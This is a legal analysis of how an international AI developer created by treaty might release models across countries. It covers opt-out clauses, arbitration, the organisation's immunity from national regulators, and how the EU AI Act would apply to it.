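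Intelsat's history also doesn't show what happens when a country and the organisation disagree about safety. Intelsat carried other people's conversations and had no part in what they said. The FCC worried mainly about prices and fair competition. A health ministry that objects to a model's advice has a different kind of complaint, and nothing in Intelsat's record shows that its members would have tolerated many refusals on such grounds.

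### Four clauses and one contested release

A treaty clause on deployment would remove all this uncertainty. Suppose the organisation approves a model on 1 March and sends its test results to every member that day. Kenya's regulator finds that the model gives unsafe dosing advice in Swahili and wants to keep it out of the country. The four clauses in this table are illustrations, not proposals from any named author.

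| Type of clause | Draft wording | What happens in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Full national control | "The Organisation may offer a model in a member's territory only with that member's permission, which the member may refuse, limit or withdraw under its own law." | The model stays out until Kenya gives permission. |
| Reasoned opt-out | "Members shall admit an approved model, but any member may exclude or restrict it at home by publishing reasons based on local conditions." | Kenya publishes its Swahili results and can keep the model out for as long as the problem lasts. |
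| Time-limited objection | "No approved model may enter a member's territory for 60 days. A member that objects in that time may keep it out for another 180 days while the Organisation reviews the objection. The Organisation's decision is then final." | If Kenya objects on 20 April, it can keep the model out until 17 October at the latest. It must then accept the result of the review. |
| Binding central approval | "Members shall admit every model that the Organisation has approved." | The model enters on 1 March. Kenya can only ask the Organisation to reconsider. |

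The clauses also differ in what happens if a regulator does nothing. Under full national control, an overworked office in a small country keeps the model out if it doesn't reply. Under the other three clauses, the model is allowed in unless someone acts. For a country with few experts, this difference may matter more than the wording about reasons.

The time-limited objection could become a permanent refusal. If the organisation replaced its model every four months, a newer version would be out before Kenya's 180 days ended, and Kenya could object to that one and to each of its successors. Repeated objections would then give a country more protection than a single well-founded one. To prevent this, the drafters would have to stop a member from raising the same objection twice unless the fault was still there.

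A reasoned opt-out would lead to disputes over what counts as a local condition. The term clearly covers dosing advice in Swahili but not help with building weapons. One harder case would be a government citing "public order" to stop the model from discussing an election.

Publishing a model's weights would cause problems under every clause except binding approval. If full national control covered open release, the organisation would need every member's permission to publish weights, so one refusal would block the release worldwide. If it didn't, anyone in Kenya could download a model that Kenya had refused. The treaty would need a separate rule for publishing weights, perhaps requiring a large majority vote and a waiting period. A reasoned opt-out would then apply only to companies and public bodies that use the model in Kenya.

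### Who would settle the dispute

MacAskill's draft has no procedure for settling disputes. If the final treaty had none either, Kenya and the organisation might have nowhere to take their dispute. Only states can be parties to a contentious case at the ICJ, so the organisation could neither sue nor be sued there. Kenya could sue another member only if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Vienna Convention offers non-binding conciliation, but only for disputes about whether a treaty is invalid or whether a state can end or suspend it.

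Intelsat also began without an arbitration agreement. Its members signed the *Agreement on Arbitration supplementary to the Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements* (UK Parliament, 1965) two months after the first satellite launch, and it took effect only in November 1966. The 1971 treaty made arbitration compulsory for legal disputes that member states couldn't settle with each other or with Intelsat within a reasonable time. Each side named one arbitrator, and those two chose a third from a standing panel of legal experts. If the responding side refused to name an arbitrator, the panel's chairman named one, so the refusal couldn't block the case.

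The arbitrators could also annul a decision by one of Intelsat's own bodies for breaking the treaty, and that ruling bound every member. An AI treaty with binding central approval would need this power most. Kenya couldn't ask arbitrators to prefer its regulator's judgement, but it could ask whether the organisation had followed its own testing rules, for example by testing the model in Swahili at all. With a reasoned opt-out, the organisation would be more likely to bring the case, to argue that Kenya's reasons weren't really local. Under full national control there would be little to arbitrate, except perhaps a claim that a member had refused every model in bad faith.

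Lawyers alone would be poor judges of error rates, so the panel should include people who can test models. Delay would be a bigger problem. Intelsat's rules allowed 60 days to name the second arbitrator and another 30 to choose the third, so three months could pass before the tribunal existed, and by then the model might be nearly obsolete. Intelsat's arbitrators could recommend temporary measures, but only after they were appointed. In practice, the side that gets its way during those months would win most disputes, so the treaty should specify whether a contested model stays available until the arbitrators decide.

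## Whether the organisation's immunity protects the models it releases

Suppose the treaty leaves Kenya free to refuse the organisation's model, and Kenya refuses it, but the organisation keeps offering it there over the internet. The regulator orders the organisation to stop and then fines it. The organisation could argue that its immunity prevents any national authority from giving it orders or collecting money from it. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) used a similar argument to defeat a dismissed driver's claim in the Philippines.

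Nobody seems to have worked out how immunity would apply to an AI model, so the answer has to be inferred from the law on existing international organisations. The closest comparison is a long dispute over whether the EU's data protection law binds these organisations. Also helpful are several court cases about programmers, a coal plant, a shipwreck and fuel for an army.

### Where immunity comes from

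An international organisation has no territory of its own, so its offices, servers and bank accounts are in countries whose governments could use their courts and police to pressure it against the other members' interests. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that immunity keeps international organisations "free from unilateral interference by individual governments", in a passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

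Immunity can come from a multilateral treaty, the organisation's founding treaty, an agreement with the host country or a country's own legislation, according to *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, on which the EU's national data protection authorities sit. Usually only the organisation's members recognise its immunity. A country that had neither joined the international developer nor passed a law granting it immunity would normally owe it none, so a non-member's regulator could face fewer legal limits than a member's.

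International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits and from seizure of their property. Officials also may not enter their premises without permission or search their archives, a term that now includes data. Lawyers call this protection of premises and archives inviolability. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) explains that, unlike immunity from suit, inviolability applies even when there are no legal proceedings, and that it obliges the host country to guard the premises and archives as well as leave them alone.

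The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) signed an unusually modern agreement with Luxembourg in 2022 that covers its data, software, servers and virtual private networks. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and the state may not interfere "by cyber means". The agreement also protects data that a cloud company holds for the ICRC, as long as the ICRC keeps some control over it. Model weights are data on a server, so an agreement worded like this would almost certainly cover them. A regulator could ask an international developer for its weights but could not send inspectors to copy them without approval.

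Immunity covers only what an organisation needs for its functions, which could limit the protection an AI developer receives. If the treaty made supplying models to the public one of the organisation's functions, immunity would probably cover that service. If the treaty mentioned only training, a national court might decide that running a chatbot for Kenyan banks fell outside those functions. The organisation would therefore have reason to argue for a broad reading of its treaty, which would support its claims both to a right to deploy models and to immunity when it did so.

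### Waiver

An organisation can waive its immunity in a particular case. The president of the European Patent Organisation (EPO), for example, must waive immunity where it would prevent the normal course of justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation's interests. But the president decides whether both conditions are met, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asked the European Commission to clarify how much discretion the president has.

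The EPO must also cooperate with its members' authorities on matters such as public health and labour inspection. An AI treaty could add AI regulators to such a list. This might still give regulators little power, because the Commission told the board that the EPO could refuse requests from police and security services despite its duty to cooperate. The EPO had never received such a request, so nobody has tested this.

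A waiver also has to cover each kind of action a regulator might take. Under the UN's 1946 immunities convention, an organisation that agrees to let a court hear a case has not agreed to let anyone seize its property if it loses. A Kenyan regulator would want the treaty itself to include a standing waiver covering investigations, orders and the collection of fines. If the organisation only promised to consider requests for waiver one by one, it would decide each time whether the regulator could act against it.

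### Exempt from the law or only from its enforcement

The EDPB distinguishes privileges, which generally exempt an organisation from a law, from immunities, which exempt it from legal process and enforcement. For example, an ambassador who speeds breaks the law, but the police can't prosecute them. If their government waives immunity, a court can try them for that offence. An ambassador who is exempt from a tax doesn't owe it, so waiving their immunity from suit would not create a debt.

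Whether an organisation is subject to a law but immune, or not subject to it at all, would also affect people who have no immunity when the law concerns an AI model. Suppose Portuguese law requires anyone who offers a medical chatbot to test it in Portuguese first, and the organisation doesn't. If the organisation is subject to that law but immune, its chatbot is unlawful in Portugal, and a hospital that knowingly uses it may face legal action. If the immunity were later waived, the regulator could also pursue the organisation for the original breach. If the law doesn't apply to the organisation, it has broken no rule, and the regulator could act against the hospital only if the hospital had failed to meet a duty of its own.

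A treaty can settle in advance whether an international organisation must obey national law, as ITER's does by requiring it to obey French nuclear law. Without such a clause, lawyers disagree, and their disagreement is most fully documented for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Two positions on the GDPR

The GDPR has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018, and it can apply to bodies elsewhere that serve people in the EU. It refers to international organisations many times, mostly in rules about sending data to them, but never states whether they must obey it. *The GDPR and International Organizations* (Kuner, 2020) describes two positions on this question.

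The GDPR doesn't apply to international organisations. It mentions them together with countries outside the EU, which suggests that its drafters considered them subject to a different body of law. The EU must also respect international law, and an adviser to its highest court has argued that EU law applies outside the EU only in exceptional situations.

On the second position, a lawyer should ask whether an organisation's activities fall within the GDPR's ordinary scope before considering the organisation's immunity. The GDPR's drafters could have included international organisations in its list of exemptions but did not, and they even regulated transfers of EU data from one organisation to another. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court put fundamental rights in EU law, which include data protection, ahead of obligations under a UN Security Council resolution. Kuner adds that a blanket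 exemption seems unlikely because international organisations range from bodies that serve the whole world to some that are little more than interest groups.

The European Commission has informally taken the position that the GDPR does not apply to international organisations, because they generally have immunity. The ICRC (2022) quotes it as having told them that this is so "even when located in the EU". The Commission still applies the rules on transfers to anyone in the EU who sends data to these organisations. The European Data Protection Board was more guarded, writing in its 2019 guidelines that the GDPR applies "without prejudice" to international law, including immunities.

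Kuner finds the board's statement almost obvious and the Commission's reasoning unconvincing, because in diplomatic law immunity blocks enforcement without removing liability. He seems right, since if immunity kept the GDPR from applying, an organisation could bring itself under the regulation by waiving immunity in a single lawsuit, which would be an odd way to determine a law's scope. But this defeats only the Commission's argument, because the argument from the GDPR's wording doesn't depend on immunity.

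The UN has a better argument than the Commission does. Its immunities convention protects its property and assets from interference by "legislative action" as well as by courts and officials. If data counts as property, a law regulating the UN's data could itself be forbidden interference. CKN's *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (2023), a summary from a Dutch research network on China, takes this view of UN data stored in China and concludes that neither Chinese nor European law applies to it directly. If an AI treaty copied the words "legislative action", the organisation could therefore argue that a national AI law doesn't apply to its models' weights at all.

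### Hard and soft enforcement

Kuner thinks the dispute becomes clearer when one asks how the GDPR could be enforced rather than whether it applies. "Hard" enforcement means an order from a court or a data protection authority, and immunity will generally block it. "Soft" enforcement is pressure from those who deal with the organisation. An EU agency may refuse to fund it unless it follows the GDPR, or a software supplier may insist on a contract clause requiring it to do so. An organisation can't plead immunity against a supplier that walks away, and usually it can avoid the pressure only by doing without the money or the service. It may also worry that giving in would look like a waiver of its immunity.

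An international developer that depended on sales would be more exposed to soft enforcement than a refugee agency. A bank in Frankfurt could refuse to buy access until the developer promised to meet the bank's legal duties, and if every bank in Frankfurt did the same, the developer would probably agree. The pressure would be weaker if the developer had an exclusive right and the banks had no other supplier.

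The UN's experience suggests that soft enforcement works, since the GDPR caused it problems without any authority having to issue it an order. *Is the EU Engaging in Impermissible Indirect Regulation of UN Action?*, an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that in May 2020 the UN complained that companies and charities were reluctant to send it data it needed because they feared fines. It was also struggling to agree terms with service providers, and the GDPR was hindering voluntary funding from the EU and its members.

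### What courts and regulators have said since 2020

Kuner hoped for some guidance from *WS v Germany*, a case before the EU's highest court about a man wanted through Interpol, the international police organisation. A German court had asked, among other things, whether Interpol protected personal data adequately. In May 2021 the EU court declined to answer that question, ruling it inadmissible.

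The UN's chief lawyer meanwhile hardened his position, arguing in a letter to the board, the United Nations' *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), that EU law may not regulate the UN "directly or indirectly". He claimed that UN data is inviolable whoever holds it, including suppliers. He objected particularly to draft contract clauses that would have let individuals enforce GDPR rights against UN bodies. He also pointed out that the UN Charter takes priority over its members' other treaties, including those that created the EU. A new AI organisation could not use that last argument unless it became part of the UN system, and perhaps not even then.

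The board's chair, Talus (2024), replied three months later that anyone subject to EU law who sends personal data to an international organisation must follow the GDPR's transfer rules. But she accepted that bodies other than national authorities and courts could provide oversight and redress, and noted that no organisation would have to use the draft clauses. JD Supra's *How does GDPR apply to the transfer of personal data* quotes a 2020 letter in which the board had already told the UN that service providers in the EU have "specific (and limited) obligations" of their own when they work for a body outside the GDPR.

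The two sides therefore disagree mainly about intermediaries. EJIL: Talk! explains that private companies in principle remain under the law of the country where they operate, even when their customer is an international organisation. The UN would exempt companies when they act on its instructions, but the board would not. For now, European companies face a greater risk from the board's members than from the UN.

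The EU worked around this problem for one organisation in July 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) recognised the EPO's internal data protection rules as essentially equivalent to the GDPR. It was the first such recognition for an international organisation. The EPO has its own data protection officer and a board of three outside experts. A member of the public who is unhappy with the EPO's final decision on a complaint can go to an independent arbitrator appointed by the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The EPO pays the arbitrator's fees, and the result is binding.

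EU companies and patent offices can now send data to the EPO without further authorisation. The Commission will review the arrangement at least every four years and can suspend it if the EPO's standards fall. The Commission didn't have to claim any power over the EPO, because it controls the senders. It also avoided the question of whether the GDPR applies directly to the EPO. One recital preserves the GDPR's direct application to "such entities" where they fall within its territorial scope, but the preceding sentence mentions both the EPO and the senders, so the phrase could include the EPO or mean only the senders.

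An international developer could seek similar recognition for its testing rules and complaints procedure. But the EU can control transfers of personal data because someone in Europe has to send the data. A model's answers come into Europe from outside, and a person in Lisbon can get them from the organisation's own website without going through a European company. Even under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board doesn't treat data that people hand over directly as a transfer. Soft enforcement therefore depends on business customers and licensees, and largely misses people who use the online service on their own.

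### Another way to get justice

Courts have also set limits on immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt while formally employed by outside companies. When the work ended, they claimed that they had become the agency's employees under German law. German courts refused to hear the case because of the agency's immunity, and the programmers complained that this denied them access to a court.

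The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the programmers but set out a test in which an important factor is whether people have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The programmers could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. In the later *Klausecker* decision, which concerned an unsuccessful job applicant at the EPO, the court accepted an offer of arbitration as an alternative.

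IAPP raises the possibility that an organisation with no internal means of redress would automatically lose its immunity. The court rejected this in 2013, when it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica who had no other remedy against the UN. But peacekeeping under the Security Council's authority is an extreme case, and a court might be less willing to uphold the immunity of an organisation that sold software.

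An international developer would be wise to offer arbitration to anyone its models harmed. If a German patient were harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice and could not get compensation anywhere, a German court would have some reason to set the developer's immunity aside. That wouldn't help a regulator much, because the right of access to a court belongs to the patient, and a health ministry can't use it to justify an order withdrawing the chatbot.

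### When an organisation does business

In the United States, by contrast, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations that the president designates the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments in the United States over commercial activities. It was unclear whether this change also applied to international organisations.

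In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that organisations covered by the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 have only the immunity that foreign governments have today. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, where it has its headquarters, over pollution they blamed on the plant.

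The villagers still lost, because a suit falls within the commercial exception only if it is based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. In 2020 the trial court found that this suit was based on the building and running of a plant in India, even though the corporation had made its decisions in Washington. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

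Any company can sell access to a model, so American courts would probably treat such sales as commercial. An American customer whom the service harmed in the United States would have a much stronger case than the villagers had. A Kenyan customer would have to persuade an American court that the harm came from what the organisation did on American soil, such as running the model on servers in Virginia, rather than from events in Nairobi. The 1945 act also sets only a default level of immunity. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it more protection, and the act lets the president reduce its immunity by executive order. The United States would hold most of the votes in MacAskill's organisation, and the American president could also decide how far Americans may sue it.

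Two European judgments from 2020 deal with activity that falls between public and commercial. The first concerned a ferry sailing under the Panamanian flag that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued Rina, the Italian company that had inspected and certified the ship, in Genoa. Rina argued that it shared Panama's immunity because it had acted for Panama. The EU's highest court held that immunity did not prevent the Italian courts from hearing the case unless Rina had been using public powers, and that certifying ships for a fee under a contract was not a use of such powers.

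The other case, *SHAPE v Supreme*, involved NATO's military headquarters in Europe. The Supreme companies had supplied fuel for the mission in Afghanistan and claimed that the headquarters owed them money. They got a Dutch court to freeze funds in a Belgian account, and the headquarters invoked its immunity to have the freeze lifted. The EU's highest court held that a plea of immunity does not by itself take such a dispute outside the EU's rules on civil and commercial cases. The Dutch Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the headquarters' immunity from the main claim in 2021.

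Both judgments concern which courts can hear a case, not how much immunity an organisation has. *Rina* is more useful for AI because it shows that a company doesn't acquire immunity just by working for someone who has it. If a firm that tests models for the international developer certified a dangerous model as safe, people harmed by the model might be able to sue the firm even if they couldn't sue the developer. *SHAPE v Supreme* shows that an ordinary contract with an international organisation can still leave suppliers and customers without a court to hear their claims.

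### The Enterprise

Governments have already designed a treaty body that would do business without full immunity. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters. The convention also provided for a commercial arm, the Enterprise, that would do its own mining.

The Authority has immunity from legal process unless it waives it. The Enterprise's statute, in an annex to the convention, gives it much less protection. People can sue the Enterprise in any member state where it has an office, has appointed an agent to receive legal papers, has signed a contract for goods or services, has issued securities or otherwise does business. The Enterprise and its employees must also respect local law wherever they operate.

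The Enterprise keeps some protection. A creditor can't seize its property until a court has given final judgment against it, and governments may not confiscate that property by executive or legislative action. Members also may not impose discriminatory restrictions on it, so a country could hold it to the same rules as other mining companies but couldn't write a special rule to drive it out.

An AI treaty could copy this division. The laboratory that trained the models would keep its immunity, so no government could seize the weights or raid the data centre. A separate commercial arm would run the online service, sign the licences, and answer to regulators and courts in every country where it had users. Under a clause like the Enterprise's, offering a paid service to Kenyan banks would give Kenyan courts jurisdiction. The drafters would also need to mention regulators, because the Enterprise's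 statute deals mainly with lawsuits and doesn't specify whether an authority could impose a fine without going to court.

The Enterprise has never mined anything, so nobody knows how well its statute would work. But the statute shows that negotiators who expected a treaty body to compete with companies saw no need to give it the immunity of a diplomatic mission.

### What immunity would cover in each release route

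Whether the organisation's immunity protects a model would depend on how the model reached its users. The table applies where the country has granted the organisation ordinary immunity and the organisation hasn't waived it.

| Release route | Action against the organisation | Action against others | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Immunity blocks suits, fines and orders to stop, except perhaps over commercial activity in countries such as the US | Business customers must obey local law | Inviolable on the organisation's servers, and probably on rented ones |
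| Licensed company | The same, but a regulator would seldom need to act against the organisation | The licensee must obey local law, unless the treaty exempts it | Open to dispute if the organisation keeps some control over the licensee's copy |
| Published weights | Immunity blocks claims over the decision to publish | Websites, firms and users must obey local law | No protection for copies that anyone can download |

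Immunity belongs to the organisation and does not extend to its models. A bank that rejects a loan application on a model's advice can't plead the developer's immunity, and neither can a person who uses the model to commit fraud. The same is true of a licensee, which may also have trouble recovering a fine from the organisation because it would need a contract with an arbitration clause to make a claim.

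The licensee's copy of the weights is the hardest case. Raab-Gray and Marelli discuss a test under which an organisation keeps control of data if it can access, change and delete the data or transfer it to someone else. An international developer worried about theft would probably insist on being able to shut down or erase every licensed copy, which would help it argue that the weights were still part of its archives, even on a company's computers in Nairobi. The Kenyan regulator could still order the company to stop offering the model, but if it seized the servers to examine the weights, the organisation might accuse Kenya of breaking the treaty.

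A treaty could also deliberately extend some immunity to licensees. Luxembourg agreed that people who work for the ICRC under contract, including the staff of its service providers, can't be made to disclose what they learn in that work, although the ICRC can waive this protection. The rule makes sense for lists of prisoners and refugees. If an AI treaty copied it, a licensee's engineers could refuse to tell a regulator how the model had failed unless the regulator obtained a waiver from the organisation.

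## Whether the EU AI Act would apply

An organisation with immunity can still break the law, even if its immunity might stop a European regulator from collecting a fine. Whether an international developer would break European law by offering its model in the EU depends largely on the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from AI systems, which are the products people use, such as a chatbot built on a model. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement, an arrangement Marcelin (2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

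No named author seems to have applied the Act to an international developer, so the answers must be inferred from its text and EU case law. EU countries have already given the Commission the main authority over the most capable models, so a German official who wanted to block one would usually have to persuade the Commission first.

### Which organisations the Act covers

Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use what its system produces. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can be any "public authority, agency or other body", even if someone else develops the model for it. An organisation created by treaty fits easily under "other body", and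 it makes no difference whether it charges for the model.

Article 2(4) excludes international organisations and the public authorities of non-EU countries from the Act only when they use AI systems under an agreement on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, and only if they adequately protect people's fundamental rights. The drafters presumably had bodies such as Interpol in mind. An international developer that sold a chatbot to banks would not qualify.

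This exclusion is narrow, which suggests that the Act covers other international organisations. It refers to organisations "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", which would make no sense if no international organisation could fall within that scope. The condition about fundamental rights would also be pointless, because an organisation that failed to meet it would lose an exemption it had never needed. The drafters evidently assumed that foreign public authorities could fall within the Act even though they too have immunity. The GDPR has no wording as clear as this, so lawyers still argue about whether it covers international organisations.

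There is also a reasonable case that the Act would not apply to an international developer. The exclusion mentions only organisations that use AI systems, so it may show that they can be deployers without showing that they can be providers of models. *Recital 23* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that the Act should apply to the EU's own institutions and agencies, but no recital says the same of organisations that the EU doesn't control. A court that wanted to avoid a conflict with international law might require clearer wording before holding that the Act covers a body founded mostly by non-European states.

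The case for coverage looks stronger. Article 2(1) lists providers and deployers together and does not suggest that a body could be one but not the other. The recital about EU institutions has a simpler explanation. The GDPR doesn't bind those institutions, which have their own data protection law, so the drafters had to make clear that the AI Act would. But the UN's lawyers reject even indirect regulation by the EU, so they would probably dispute this reading too.

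A developer that gave its model away might have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. A model counts as on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it for free. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, non-profit bodies can carry on such an activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply the product. An organisation that provided its model only to public hospitals, as a public service, could argue that its activity wasn't commercial. That argument would fail for a finished system, because the Act also covers supplying a system to its first user, whether or not the supply is commercial.

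### Research before release

The Act does not apply to most of a laboratory's work. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, along with their output. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), states that the Act's duties apply once a research model goes on the market.

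MAGIC's consortium could therefore use a model internally to discover an antibiotic and publish the molecule without the Act applying to either. Medicines law would still apply to the antibiotic. Since Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's first products to be scientific breakthroughs, the Act might apply to little of its work for years.

The research exemption is hard to reconcile with a provider's duty to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models. The Commission interprets this duty as including models still in development. The two rules are most consistent if the duty applies only to developers that intend to release the model in the EU, because other developers won't be providers there. Members of MacAskill's organisation vote on when to deploy a model. Until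 that vote, its lawyers could say that nobody had decided to enter the European market, and the Commission might not learn of the model until training was over.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times MAGIC's suggested threshold and a hundredth of the limit that MacAskill sets for countries outside his organisation. The presumption would therefore cover every model above MacAskill's limit, but not all the models over which MAGIC's consortium would have an exclusive right. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact justify it.

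Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the model, give firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

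A developer that took safety seriously would do much of what the Act requires anyway. It might resist the requirements to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, which have little to do with preventing catastrophes. A treaty organisation founded by nine countries with different copyright laws may not see why it should follow Europe's, though no EU company can opt out of these requirements either.

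None of these duties amounts to a licence. After notifying the Commission, a provider can release the model without waiting for a reply, so the EU would have to act after the release.

The provider's representative in Europe partly substitutes for a licence. Regulators can write to it instead of the provider. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It would be an ordinary person or company, so it would have no legal immunity unless the treaty gave it some. However, the Act's fines for representatives apply to high-risk systems, not models, so an uncooperative representative would risk little.

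### What the Commission can do about a model

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model, using access through an online connection or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

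Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to back its requests with fines on model providers of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. An organisation funded by its members might have no turnover in the usual sense, in which case the maximum fine would be €15 million. That is well under 1% of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost in 2028, so the fine might not deter the organisation even if it had no immunity.

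Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern about systemic risk across the EU. Oddly, the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model carries only the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to try milder measures first. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", meaning talks with the provider's engineers, as its first choice.

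These powers suit dangers that are the same everywhere. A model that gave bad medical advice only in Portuguese would not obviously be a systemic risk to the Union, and the Portuguese authorities could only ask the Commission to act. Companies that build products on the model can also complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

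### What national authorities can do about systems

National authorities have much more power over AI systems than over AI models. If one finds that a system breaks the Act, it can order the company responsible to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

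If nobody objects, the ban stands. If someone does, the Commission decides within six months of receiving notice of the ban. If it sides with the authority, every other member state must also act against the system. Otherwise, the authority must lift the ban. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadline is 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

An authority can act even against a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act. *Article 82* of the Act applies when such a system still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must require the company to remove the danger, and the European Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This is the closest the Act comes to letting a country disagree with a central assessment, and it resembles the emergency brake in EU medicines law.

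That power is not yet very useful, because the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities must rely mainly on the Act's transparency rules and its list of banned practices.

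Since 2 December 2026 that list has included systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system isn't intended for this can still break the rule if users can easily get such images from it and it lacks adequate safeguards. An international developer that tested its image model only for catastrophic risks could pass its own assessment and still sell an illegal product in Europe.

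### How the Digital Omnibus moved power to Brussels

Under the Act's 2024 text, the AI Office could "monitor and supervise" a system if its provider had also built the underlying model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). That text did not stop national authorities from acting too. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only authority for such systems from 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

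The new rule also applies when the builders of the model and the system belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same business). An international developer might follow the law of the sea convention and separate its laboratory from a commercial arm. EU law would probably treat the two as one undertaking, so the split would not return supervision to national authorities.

National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas even when one provider builds both the model and the system. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists these areas as products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, along with critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. National authorities also still supervise independent businesses and public bodies that use the system. But the AI Office supervises any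 system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the model.

For the rest, a national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office must take "utmost account" of it and reply within four months on whether it will act. This arrangement benefits an ordinary company, which deals with one supervisor instead of 27. With an international developer, the arrangement would also sideline the officials who know most about local hospitals and law.

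In return, the AI Office gained the power to order access to a system, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies. It can inspect business premises only in the EU, so it cannot inspect servers in Singapore.

A national authority can also use the EU's general law on market surveillance, which applies to AI systems under *Article 74* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). That law lets an authority order internet companies to restrict access to a website when nothing else would remove a serious risk. This may be its most useful power against an organisation with immunity, because the order would go to a telecoms company in Frankfurt rather than to the organisation itself.

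### Whether a treaty could override the Act

The effect of the AI organisation's founding treaty depends on who signs it. Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an agreement that the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states. The EU's highest court ranks such agreements above ordinary EU laws and below the EU's own founding treaties. If the EU joined the organisation, and the organisation's treaty required members to admit every approved model, that treaty would override the AI Act wherever the two conflicted. A treaty that mentioned only training would create no such conflict.

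Even with a clear clause, the organisation might struggle to use the treaty in court. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping companies argued that an EU law on pollution from ships conflicted with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the EU had joined. The court declined to test the law against the convention, because the convention mainly governs relations between states and doesn't generally give rights to individuals. The court could treat an AI treaty the same way. The drafters would do better to have the EU amend the AI Act when it joins the treaty.

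If the member states joined the organisation but the EU did not, the AI Act would prevail within the EU. Germany, for example, may not have the power to promise that it will admit models regardless of the Act, because Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU alone the power to make international agreements that could affect its common rules. If Germany made the promise anyway, it would still have to obey the Act and would be responsible to the organisation's other members for breaking the promise.

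Article 351 TFEU protects a member state's commitments to non-EU countries only if the state made them before 1958 or before it joined the EU. Some lawyers wanted to extend the article to later agreements in fields where the EU had not yet legislated. In 2022 the court refused to apply the article to a 1978 extradition treaty between Germany and the United States. The extension wouldn't have protected an AI treaty anyway, because the EU has already legislated in that field with the AI Act.

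The article could still help a future member of the EU. Suppose Ukraine joined the AI organisation in 2028 and the EU in 2032. Ukraine could keep its earlier promises to the organisation's non-EU members for a while, but it would have to take all appropriate steps to remove the conflict with EU law. It would first try to renegotiate, and if that failed, it might have to leave the organisation.

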